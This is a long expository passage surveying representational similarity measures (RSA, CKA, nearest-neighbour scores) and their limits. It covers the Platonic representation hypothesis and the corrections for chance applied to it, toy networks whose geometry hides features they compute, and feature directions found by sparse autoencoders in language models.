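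Changing the images deliberately is a stronger test. If someone adds the pixel for dogs to a photograph of a ship, the normal network should still classify it as a ship, while the pixel network should classify it as a dog. A few such images can distinguish two networks that agree on thousands of ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues generalized this test with controversial stimuli, which are images chosen because rival models make different predictions about them.

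Dujmović and colleagues also consider RSA useful for comparing a brain or network with matrices built from rival hypotheses, such as brightness and shape, because each of these matrices represents a specified property. The comparison can distinguish the hypotheses only if the rival properties produce different matrices for the chosen images, which the experimenter has to check before collecting data.

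Researchers can test the comparison method itself with a model-recovery simulation, in which they generate artificial data from one known network and check whether the method identifies that network among several candidates. Avitan and Golan (2025) did this in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* for a method that fits a linear readout to each network before scoring it. They found that the highest-scoring network was often not the one that had produced the data.

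## What CKA scores between networks show

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA in 2019 and tested it on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer design on the CIFAR-10 photographs, each from different random starting weights. Under a good measure, the fifth layer of one network should be more similar to the fifth layer of another than to that network's fourth or sixth. For every layer, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and checked whether it had the same position.

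Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's. Five versions of an older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), scored between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent. Guessing would score roughly 10 per cent.

CCA finds weighted sums of one layer's units that correlate with weighted sums of the other's. In its basic form, it counts every matched direction equally, however little the activations vary along it. CKA weights each match by the variance along both directions, so the few directions with the most variance largely determine the score. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, two networks' activations matched along only about ten directions, and there were ten classes.

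However, on transformers, the design behind modern language models, all the measures did reasonably well and linear CKA had no clear lead. The test also checks only whether the right layer scores higher than the wrong ones, so it does not show what a score of 0.8 means or whether two layers with that score separate the same concepts.

### Moving a few points

A low CKA score does not mean that two networks work differently. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that if someone moves some of the activation vectors in a set, or even just one, ever farther in one direction, the linear CKA between the original and altered sets approaches a limit that is usually low.

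Suppose a layer has two units and a researcher compares 100 inputs, with 25 at each of the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second network produces the same activations except for one input, which it places at (11, 0) instead of (1, 0). The distances among the other 99 inputs, which make up 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs, are identical in the two networks. A classifier that sorts inputs by which of the four directions they point in would make no mistakes in either network. But after centring, XᵀX has 50 and 50 on its diagonal, YᵀX has 60 and 50, and YᵀY has 169 and 50, with zeros elsewhere, so

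CKA = (60² + 50²) / [√(50² + 50²) × √(169² + 50²)] ≈ 6,100 / (70.7 × 176.2) ≈ 0.49.

If the second network places the input at (101, 0), the score drops to about 0.035. Moving the input farther lowers the score towards 0.014, the limit the theorem gives for this case.

Davari and colleagues also shifted the activations for whole classes in a network with the same design as the one in the 2019 test. They recorded its activations for 10,000 photographs and fitted a linear classifier to find the flat boundaries that best separated the ten classes. They then shifted one class's activations in a direction that did not cross any boundary. As the distance grew, CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly zero, although the classifier still sorted more than 90 per cent of the photographs correctly.

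In another experiment, they retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its own layers. They could make all the layers look nearly identical, with accuracy falling only from 85.9 to 85.5 per cent. They could also make the table of scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. The training didn't specify how the network should change the scores, but in one retrained network the activations for part of a single class had moved far away from all the others.

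These were deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues accept that some may not occur in many applications. But outliers also occur naturally. A 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which Davari's team cites, found that a few dominant inputs were responsible for the high CKA scores among the later layers of large networks. Networks can also compute the same function with different geometries without anyone manipulating them.

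The low CKA scores in these cases reflect a real change in geometry. If all the ships move far away from the other classes, the distances between ships and everything else change, which matters to anyone who treats those distances as distances between concepts. But the low score doesn't establish a difference in function. Inferring similar function from a high score can also be wrong. Davari and colleagues describe work by Ding and colleagues, who removed the low-variance directions from a network's activations. CKA hardly changed, even when classifiers trained on the remaining activations became much less accurate.

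### Scores compared with behaviour

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested how well similarity scores track behaviour in networks that nobody has manipulated. They compared 19 vision networks on 20 sets of images. For each set, they trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and measured how similarly each pair of networks behaved, for instance whether they made the same mistakes. They then correlated this with how similar the pair's activations were.

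| Measure of activation similarity | Average correlation with similarity in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes (fit after rotation) | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction of one network's units from the other's | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear prediction probably does badly because it is too flexible. A weighted sum of a trained network's units can predict an untrained network's activations well, even though the two networks behave very differently. The three measures at the top of the table all depend on the overall geometry of the activations. The 19 networks included untrained versions of several designs, and both behaviour and the best activation measures separated trained from untrained networks sharply. Much of the correlation may come from this easy distinction, and Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore finer distinctions.

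Another possible requirement is that a measure should group networks by design and training method. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Measures* that RSA did this best and linear prediction worst, but they did not test CKA. In Bo and colleagues' experiments, design families differed little in behaviour, so a measure that separates them well may be detecting differences that have little effect on behaviour.

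The broadest comparison is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers 24 similarity measures and 14 network designs for images, language and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). The table gives linear CKA's results for one design for each kind of data. In the three rows about separating networks, 1 means that linear CKA always scored networks trained the same way as more similar than networks trained differently.

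| Test | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Language (BERT) | Images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with differences in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with differences in predictions | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Separating networks by how many training labels were random | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Separating networks by how reliable a planted shortcut was in training | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
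| Separating networks by how much the training data had been altered | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with how close together two layers are | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and no measure was best in all three areas. It is good at placing layers in order and, for images, at detecting large differences in training. Its scores are much less closely related to how much two similarly trained networks differ in accuracy. Even in language, it failed to separate BERT models by their use of shortcuts, though no other measure scored above 0.64 on that test.

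The perfect score for shortcuts in images is consistent with the experiments in which networks that relied on a single pixel matched normal ones, because the test images differed. Klabunde and colleagues assigned the shortcuts in their test images at random, so the shortcuts no longer matched the categories. The pixel networks also stopped matching normal networks when the test images lacked the pixel.

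### Agreement on categories and on individual images

Two image networks can get a high CKA score just because both separate the same categories. Suppose each network places ten equally common categories equally far apart, and differences between categories account for half the variance in its activations. The other half comes from differences among images of the same category, spread evenly over 90 directions. Even if these differences are unrelated across the two networks, the CKA score is high because the category differences match.

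The averages of ten categories vary along nine directions, so each of these directions has 1/18 of the variance, while each of the other 90 has 1/180. CKA squares these shares. The categories contribute 9 × (1/18)² = 1/36, and the individual images contribute 90 × (1/180)² = 1/360. Only the categories match, so

CKA = (1/36) / (1/36 + 1/360) = 10/11 ≈ 0.91.

Within any one category, the networks have nothing in common.

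*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a workshop paper, reports that this happens in real vision networks. When the images cover many categories, CKA mostly reflects agreement about categories, so it measures shared competence at the task more than a shared representation. The highest CKA scores came from the networks with the lowest capacity, not from the design family that recent work had favoured as the most universal. The paper attributes this to small networks having no room for idiosyncratic distinctions and keeping only what any competent classifier needs. When the images showed only dog breeds, differences between designs became visible.

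The paper describes the dog images as free of any category signal, but breeds are categories too. Still, the comparison shows that a researcher who wants to know whether two networks represent dogs similarly should calculate CKA on dog images alone. A score calculated on dogs, cars and teapots together can be high even if the networks differ in which dogs they represent as alike.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

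In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks become more capable, their activations converge on the same similarity structure, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are both shadows of the same world, and networks that model either well enough end up modelling that world.

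Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. The more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. A larger network can also represent more possible solutions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. If there is a single best solution, large networks should find it more often than small ones.

One study compared an image network with a language model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The image network received the pictures, and the language model received the captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten pictures with the nearest activation vectors in the image network, then the ten captions nearest to its own caption in the language model. A picture scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest pictures have captions among the ten nearest captions. The overall score is the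 average across all pictures.

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of visual tasks were more similar to one another than those that did badly. But the agreement between vision and language models was small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured a score of 0.135 for one typical combination of models on the original 1,024 pairs, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend of alignment between models" when they used CKA.

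### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated networks can have a high CKA score if their layers have many units. If two layers of d units each produce independent random activations for n inputs, their linear CKA will be roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 for layers of 256 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Random vectors with many entries all have about the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another. Both layers therefore place all the inputs about equally far apart, and this shared pattern of distances raises the CKA score.

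In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić asked in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* whether such effects could explain the apparent convergence. More capable models tend to have wider layers, which raises the score expected by chance. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers. Searching more pairs will give a higher maximum even if none of the layers are related.

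Their correction uses the same kind of shuffling as the significance test in RSA. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, recalculate the score, and repeat this several hundred times. If only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed a threshold τ, a real score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. If a larger model has a raw score of 0.50 but a threshold of 0.42, its corrected score is also 0.14, so the apparent improvement disappears. To correct for the search through layers, they apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the highest score, just as in the real comparison.

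The correction was applied to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. The table shows how strongly each measure of agreement correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| CKA with an existing bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

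Gröger and colleagues conclude that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears. That conclusion applies only to the trend in agreement, because all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict on both kinds of measure. Linear CKA also still shows some trend, with a correlation of 0.45, though the bias-corrected version shows none.

Neighbour scores held up partly because they needed little correction. If each network lists an input's k nearest neighbours among n inputs, the chance that a given item in one list also appears in the other is k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01, however many units the layers have. Agreement on neighbours is also a weaker requirement than agreement on the whole geometry. Two networks can both place a wolf and a fox among a dog's nearest neighbours but differ in how close they place them, or in how far all three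 are from a teapot. Gröger and colleagues found this pattern when a version of CKA that depends mainly on small distances showed no agreement after correction. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

### How local the agreement is

Koepke and colleagues dispute that this agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, and with so few pictures, the nearest one to a car may be the only other vehicle. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures and captions, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The image network could now find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of networks that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the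 enlarged collections. When they kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, the agreement between images and text remained stable.

Koepke and colleagues' results on ImageNet photographs with long captions also help explain why CKA scores look high. Measured by CKA, vision and language models agreed 83 to 92 per cent as much as two vision models did, but measured by RSA the figure was only 51 to 58 per cent. Three directions of variation supplied 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share coarse categories but organise the details differently. Their own figures complicate this a little, because within single ImageNet classes, vision and language models agreed 77 to 85 per cent as much as two vision models did when measured by RSA.

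They also found that the newest language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues traced at least part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, accuracy on a general-knowledge test correlated with agreement with vision models at 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. Correcting for chance did not change the 0.66 correlation. Performance on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with agreement.

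Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, image and language models shared more than three of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about five for two models of the same kind. But they too used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their results support convergence only at the coarse level that Koepke and colleagues already accept.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) looks for convergence in how activations affect a model's output, rather than in how inputs are arranged. For each word, it finds the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately matched these directions between vision and language models. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to a vision-language model's activations for part of an image changed which object the model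 reported there. This intervention provides causal evidence, which similarity scores cannot. But vision-language models usually contain a language model trained on text, so the result is weaker evidence about networks trained only on images.

### Convergence and human concepts

If all capable networks had the same geometry, a researcher could compare one of them with people and expect the result to hold for the others. The geometry would also probably not be an accident of a network's starting weights or design, though it might still differ from people's.

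Some earlier results suggest that networks can become more alike without agreeing more with people. Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models were more alike, but in Muttenthaler and colleagues' odd-one-out experiments, better ImageNet classifiers agreed with people hardly any more often. The two studies used different networks and different measures of capability, so they do not contradict each other. Other evidence links similarity among networks to agreement with people. Mahner and colleagues found that networks with more widely shared dimensions predict human similarity judgements better, and *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the structure common to vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that people make.

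The training data may explain both. People choose what to photograph, what to write about, and which differences deserve separate words. Networks trained on this material could converge, and also resemble people, because they all learned from those choices. This would be good news for a researcher who wants human-like distances, but it would weaken the argument that convergence reveals the structure of the world itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that argument on other grounds. The similarity scores concern representations in the engineering sense, the internal codes that a network produces for its inputs, but proponents of the hypothesis use them to support a metaphysical claim that reality has a unified nature.

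The present evidence also suggests that only some comparisons with people would carry over from one network to another. If networks share mainly broad neighbourhoods, and one of them groups dogs with wolves, as people do, others probably will too. But if its distances are also proportional to people's similarity ratings, that may not be true of other networks, because two networks can place the same concepts near "dog" at different distances.

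## Networks trained on features the experimenter chose

Nobody has a complete list of the features a large vision or language model computes, so researchers cannot check whether the distances between its activations reflect all of them. They can run this check on a small network trained to output features they chose. If the network outputs every feature correctly on new inputs, they know that it computes all of them. If the distances between its activations still don't reflect one of these features, then distance is an incomplete measure of what the network computes.

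### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained several kinds of network in this way. In the simplest experiment, a network received a list of 0s and 1s and had to report two features of it. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether four other inputs had an odd sum (1, 0, 1, 1 does, but 1, 0, 1, 0 doesn't). The two features were statistically independent, and the remaining inputs were noise. The network calculated both answers from the 64 activations of the last of its four hidden layers. By the end of training, it reported both features perfectly on new lists.

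They measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature by predicting the activation vectors from that feature's value alone and calculating how much of the variance the prediction explained. In *Representation biases*, a follow-up for neuroscientists, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one around 5 per cent. The average squared distance between two inputs' activations is proportional to the variance, so the easy feature contributed about ten times as much to squared distances.

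The network still relied on the hard feature. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations expected with the feature and without it, then shifted the activations by adding or subtracting multiples of this difference. A large enough shift along the easy feature's direction reversed every answer about that feature and none about the hard one. A smaller shift along the hard feature's direction was enough to reverse every answer about the hard feature, and it changed no answers about the easy one unless the shift was extremely large. But when they kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, the network still got the easy feature right every time and was no better than chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

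### Two features with different amplitudes

A layer with two units shows how this affects distances. Suppose the first unit outputs 10 for living things and 0 for objects, and the second outputs 1 for dangerous things and 0 for harmless ones. The activation vectors are then (0, 0) for a spoon, (0, 1) for a knife, (10, 0) for a rabbit and (10, 1) for a snake.

The spoon and the knife are 1 apart, as are the rabbit and the snake, and every other distance is at least 10. The snake and the knife are both dangerous, but the snake is only half a per cent closer to the knife (10) than to the spoon (about 10.05), a difference that a little noise would hide. A linear readout still recovers the second feature perfectly by checking whether the second unit is above 0.5.

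Similarity scores also fail to reveal the second feature, danger. Between this network and one that represents only whether things are alive, also with an amplitude of 10, the two sets of distances correlate at 0.99999 and linear CKA is 0.99995. Against a network that represents only danger, the correlation is −0.50 and CKA is 0.01, almost the same as the scores for a network that does not represent danger at all (−0.50 and 0).

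Stretching the second unit's activations tenfold would turn the two pairs into a square, and the next layer could cancel the stretch. But if random noise with a standard deviation of 1 were added to each of the original activations, the readout for danger would be wrong about 31 per cent of the time, while the readout for living things would almost never be wrong. Distances in this layer therefore indicate how well each distinction would survive noise, not whether the network makes it.

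### Learning order, difficulty and prevalence

The easy feature dominates partly because networks learn it first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still came to dominate. In networks trained on both together, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the networks had fully learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

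The other reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. In the simplest case, a network has to output whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 (a function called XOR). One network might use a unit for "at least one is 1" and another for "both are 1", which gives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same activations. A second network might use a unit for "only the first is 1" and another for "only the second is 1", which gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activations instead. Both networks can compute XOR correctly, but the distances between activations for the four possible inputs in one network correlate at −0.79 with those in the other.

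To allow for such differences, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance explained by the hard feature's inputs, however the network had combined them. The gap disappeared only when they both counted variance this way and trained the network on the hard feature first.

A feature's prevalence in the training data also matters. Another set of networks learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each present in half the training examples and the other in 10 per cent. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for all four. If the same holds for concepts, a network may separate inputs less by a rare concept than by a common one just because the rare one appeared in fewer training examples.

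Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers and image networks to report several features at once. Some results depend on the layer, so the table distinguishes a transformer's encoder, which reads the input, from its last layer before the output.

| Network | What it learned to report | What explained the most variance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Eight features of letter sequences | Before the output, simpler features and those reported earlier |
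| Transformer | Features of strings of nested brackets | Nesting depth in the encoder, type of the first bracket before the output |
| Transformer | Features of sentences from a small English grammar | Sentence structure in the encoder, identity of particular nouns before the output |
| Convolutional network | Colour, texture and shape of one object | Colour |
| ResNet | Colour, texture and shape of one object | Shape |

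The last two rows show how much this can matter for concept similarity. Two networks may both report colours and shapes correctly, yet one may place a red ball nearest to a red cube and the other nearest to a blue ball.

The ResNet result is also an exception to the general pattern, because colour was the easiest feature for both image networks to learn and shape the hardest. When the images contained other objects, the ResNet favoured colour and texture instead. Some of the simple networks also ended up slightly favouring the hard feature when Lampinen and colleagues combined certain training algorithms with dropout, which switches off random units during training. So a feature's difficulty alone is not enough to predict its share of the distances.

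### Similarity scores when the function is known

Since the experimenters know what each network computes, they can check whether networks with similar functions get high RSA scores. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* that such networks often do not. By RSA, networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature were most similar to networks that used only the easy one.

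Lampinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with five networks for each combination of features. The networks that computed both features looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. The hard-only networks did not look particularly similar to one another either, which one would expect if they computed the same feature in different ways. When networks learned several features each, those trained only on hard features were less similar to others trained on the same features than to networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. In the 2024 experiments, cosine distance and rank correlation gave much the same results, so the findings did not depend on the choice of Euclidean distance.

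The high score between the two-feature and easy-only networks is partly justified, because both compute the easy feature. It misleads only if someone infers that they compute nothing else. The low scores among hard-only networks raise a problem for comparisons with people and brains, in which researchers often treat the agreement between individuals as the highest score a model could reach. If individuals compute the same hard features in different ways, their agreement underestimates what they have in common, and a model could reach that score by computing only the easy features.

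The 2025 article also gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of computation without readable geometry. This method calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result that, once decrypted, matches the result of the ordinary calculation.

A toy version of homomorphic encryption, too simple to be secure, encrypts a whole number by multiplying it by 37 and keeping the remainder after division by 101. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 37, 74, 10 and 47. Adding the codes for 1 and 2 gives 111, which leaves a remainder of 10, the code for 3. But the code for 1 is closer to the code for 4 than to the code for 2. Real schemes also allow multiplication, and their designers deliberately make the codes hard to interpret.

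This proves that a system can compute with concepts even when the distances between its internal activations don't reveal how similar those concepts are, but it isn't evidence that trained networks work this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar computational demands may lead brains and networks to use simpler formats.

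### Solutions that fix the geometry and solutions that do not

*Not all solutions are created equal* found that RSA scores between deep linear networks can fluctuate while the networks' function stays the same, and it also explains when this happens. For networks with two layers of weights, it describes every solution to a task and distinguishes four types.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and has to produce the two outputs 4x₁ and x₂, so the third input is irrelevant. One possible network has the hidden activations (2x₁, x₂, 0) and multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 1 to get the outputs. Another has the hidden activations (x₁, x₂, 10x₃), multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 1, and ignores the third. The two networks always produce the same outputs, but the second network's hidden activations respond ten times as strongly to the irrelevant input as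 to either of the relevant ones.

All four types of solution make the smallest possible error on the training data. They differ in what else they minimise.

| Solution type | What it also keeps as small as possible | Does the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The overall map from input to output | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | The hidden activations and the outgoing weights | Yes |
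| Minimum weight-norm | All the weights | Yes |

A general solution can respond in any way to kinds of variation that were absent from the training data. For instance, if a fourth input was always 0 in training, changing it may change the output wildly. A least-squares solution's output does not depend on that input, but its hidden layer can still represent irrelevant inputs strongly, provided the next layer cancels or ignores them.

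The minimum weight-norm solution removes this freedom. For the output 4x₁, the incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 4, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 2 (4 + 4 = 8, compared with 1 + 16 = 17 for weights of 1 and 4). For the output x₂, both weights must be 1. Neither output depends on x₃, so any weight on it would only add to the sum and must be 0. The hidden layer can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change the distances between activations. Changing x₁ by one unit moves the activation vector by 2, changing x₂ moves it by 1, and changing x₃ doesn't move it at all.

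The minimum representation-norm solution is similar, but it limits the activations on the training data rather than the incoming weights, so an input that varies a lot gets a smaller weight. The two solutions are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally.

RSA can track function only for these two types, because only their similarity matrices don't depend on arbitrary choices. Even then, two networks can have a perfect RSA score and compute different functions. For instance, swapping the two outputs in the example would change the function without changing any of the distances between hidden activations.

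In one task from *Not all solutions are created equal*, a network received random codes for a set of items and had to report each item's place in a hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar activations. But a general solution could do the same task with the items' activations arranged in the shape of an elephant.

A network needs a constrained solution, specifically the minimum representation-norm type, to resist noise in its weights, but not to perform well on new data or resist noise in its inputs. A brain with unreliable synapses, or a network whose training favours small weights, might therefore have a geometry that reflects its task.

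### The same freedom in nonlinear networks

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, mainly of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. A network's function stays the same after adding a unit with no outgoing weights, splitting a unit's contribution between two copies, or strengthening a unit's activations and weakening its outgoing weights to match. Each change can alter the distances between activations. With enough extra units, networks that compute exactly the same XOR function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

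The range of possible RSA scores grows with the number of hidden units, up to limits that do not depend on the function the network computes. In many cases, the limits are 1 and −1, so a network can be made to match any similarity matrix almost perfectly, or to show almost the opposite pattern, without changing its output for any input. This generally holds when each input contains at least as many numbers as there are test inputs, as with almost any practical set of photographs. For 100 photographs, 4,949 extra hidden units are enough.

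Theiss and colleagues also show that keeping the weights as small as possible restores a unique geometry under certain conditions. Each unit then contributes to the similarity matrix according to how much it contributes to the function the network computes. But a unique geometry can still represent some features more strongly than others. Lampinen and colleagues report that easy features generally continued to dominate when they added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Small weights may therefore make distances more reproducible without making them reflect every feature.

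*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict these results, mostly because the paper defines similarity differently. It counts two representations as similar if they preserve the same usable information about the input, and as functionally similar if they preserve the same information about a task. The proof doesn't require the distances between activations to match.

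### From small networks to large ones

Lampinen and colleagues caution that their networks were tiny, their data were artificial, and their tasks were all classification. They also mostly used linear regression to look for features, which can miss information stored in more complicated ways. Deeper networks showed larger gaps between easy and hard features, but this does not establish what happens in models thousands of times larger.

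*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), whose authors include Lampinen and Hermann, provides some evidence from a more realistic network. It tracks more than 10,000 features in an ImageNet model during training. Complex features tended to appear later than simple ones, and the model relied more on the simple ones for its decisions. In the small networks, the easy feature's larger share of the variance was misleading because the networks needed both features equally. But if a large model does depend more on simple features, distances dominated by those features will partly reflect what the model relies on.

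Language models clearly show the amplitude problem, though feature difficulty may not be the cause. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions often dominated cosine similarity in transformer language models without dominating the models' behaviour. These dimensions were strongly related to punctuation and a word's position in the text. Correcting for them brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity.

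The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. They are trained to reproduce the activations accurately, so Lampinen and colleagues warned in 2024 that they might neglect important features with little variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance related to content unexplained.

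If networks can compute the same thing with such different geometries, it is surprising that trained networks resemble one another as much as they do. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the resemblance may come mainly from the easiest features, which dominate the distances between activations in every network. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that efficiency and the way networks learn leave only a few workable representations.

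Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, defend a version of the optimistic view. Like Huh and colleagues, they expect harder tasks to leave fewer solutions, and they prove that networks with no spare units must closely resemble each other if they solve a hard enough task. Theiss and colleagues reply that networks with spare units need not resemble each other unless something else constrains them, and that models usually grow along with the tasks people give them. The two results are compatible because both require that networks have no unnecessary activity for them to agree. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem also allows matching ReLU units to differ in scale. Two networks could therefore have matching units and still differ in whether the snake's activations are closer to the rabbit's or to the knife's.

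## Concept directions inside language models

The small network that represented a snake and a rabbit had one unit for life and one for danger. Language models represent many more features than they have units, so interpretability researchers usually look for features as directions in activation space. They can then compare the directions for two concepts, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", as well as the activation vectors for two inputs. In both cases, they can ask whether a small angle means the concepts are alike.

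### Feature directions and superposition

According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a vector of length 1, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature in the input. Most strengths are zero for any given input. A sentence about a dog in Paris might have high strengths for "dog" and "Paris" and zero for "volcano".

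A layer with m dimensions can hold at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential study of small networks, describes how a network can store more than m features by letting their directions overlap. This overlap makes the features interfere with one another. A later layer can measure the strength of "dog" by taking the dot product of x with the "dog" direction, but if "dog" and "volcano" have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a "volcano" feature of strength 1 adds 0.1 to the result. A ReLU unit with a small negative offset can remove such errors if few features are active at once. The overlaps can also be very small, since two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02.

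Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, whose training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation vector and the number of directions used to rebuild it. One such autoencoder has about 16,000 directions for a 2,304-dimensional layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b. To find out what a direction stands for, researchers read the texts that activate it most.

Maps of autoencoder dictionaries show neighbourhoods of related concepts. When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same layer, a broad feature also often splits into several narrower ones with similar directions. Critics of the simple account, in which directions overlap only for lack of room, therefore argue that the positions of the directions contain information that a list of features leaves out. Under the simple account, the cosine similarity between two directions should mean nothing. The total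 interference on a feature would matter, but not which other features caused it. Someone could replace every direction in a layer with a random one, keep the list of features and the inputs that activate them, and lose nothing important.

### Circles and clusters

The calendar is the best-known example. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity, without specifying any concepts in advance. They then rebuilt activation vectors using one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay on a circle in the right order, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Such clear structure was rare. One of the researchers later wrote that, of about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B, only the day and month groups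 seemed clearly interesting.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. They then moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the position on the circle can control the calculation. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it. A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues found that a model can also represent a cyclic concept on a circle but do the arithmetic another way.

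Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped features in Gemma-2-2b that tended to be active in the same stretch of text, ignoring their directions. They found that the members of each group also pointed in similar directions. Features for code and mathematics, for instance, occupied a different region from those for English prose. On two measures, the agreement between the groups and the directions was 954 and 74 standard deviations above what random arrangements produced. These figures rule out chance, but they are a poor guide to how strong the relation is, because even a weak pattern becomes highly significant with thousands of features.

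### How co-occurrence arranges features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference is harmful when unrelated features overlap, but can be useful when features often occur together.

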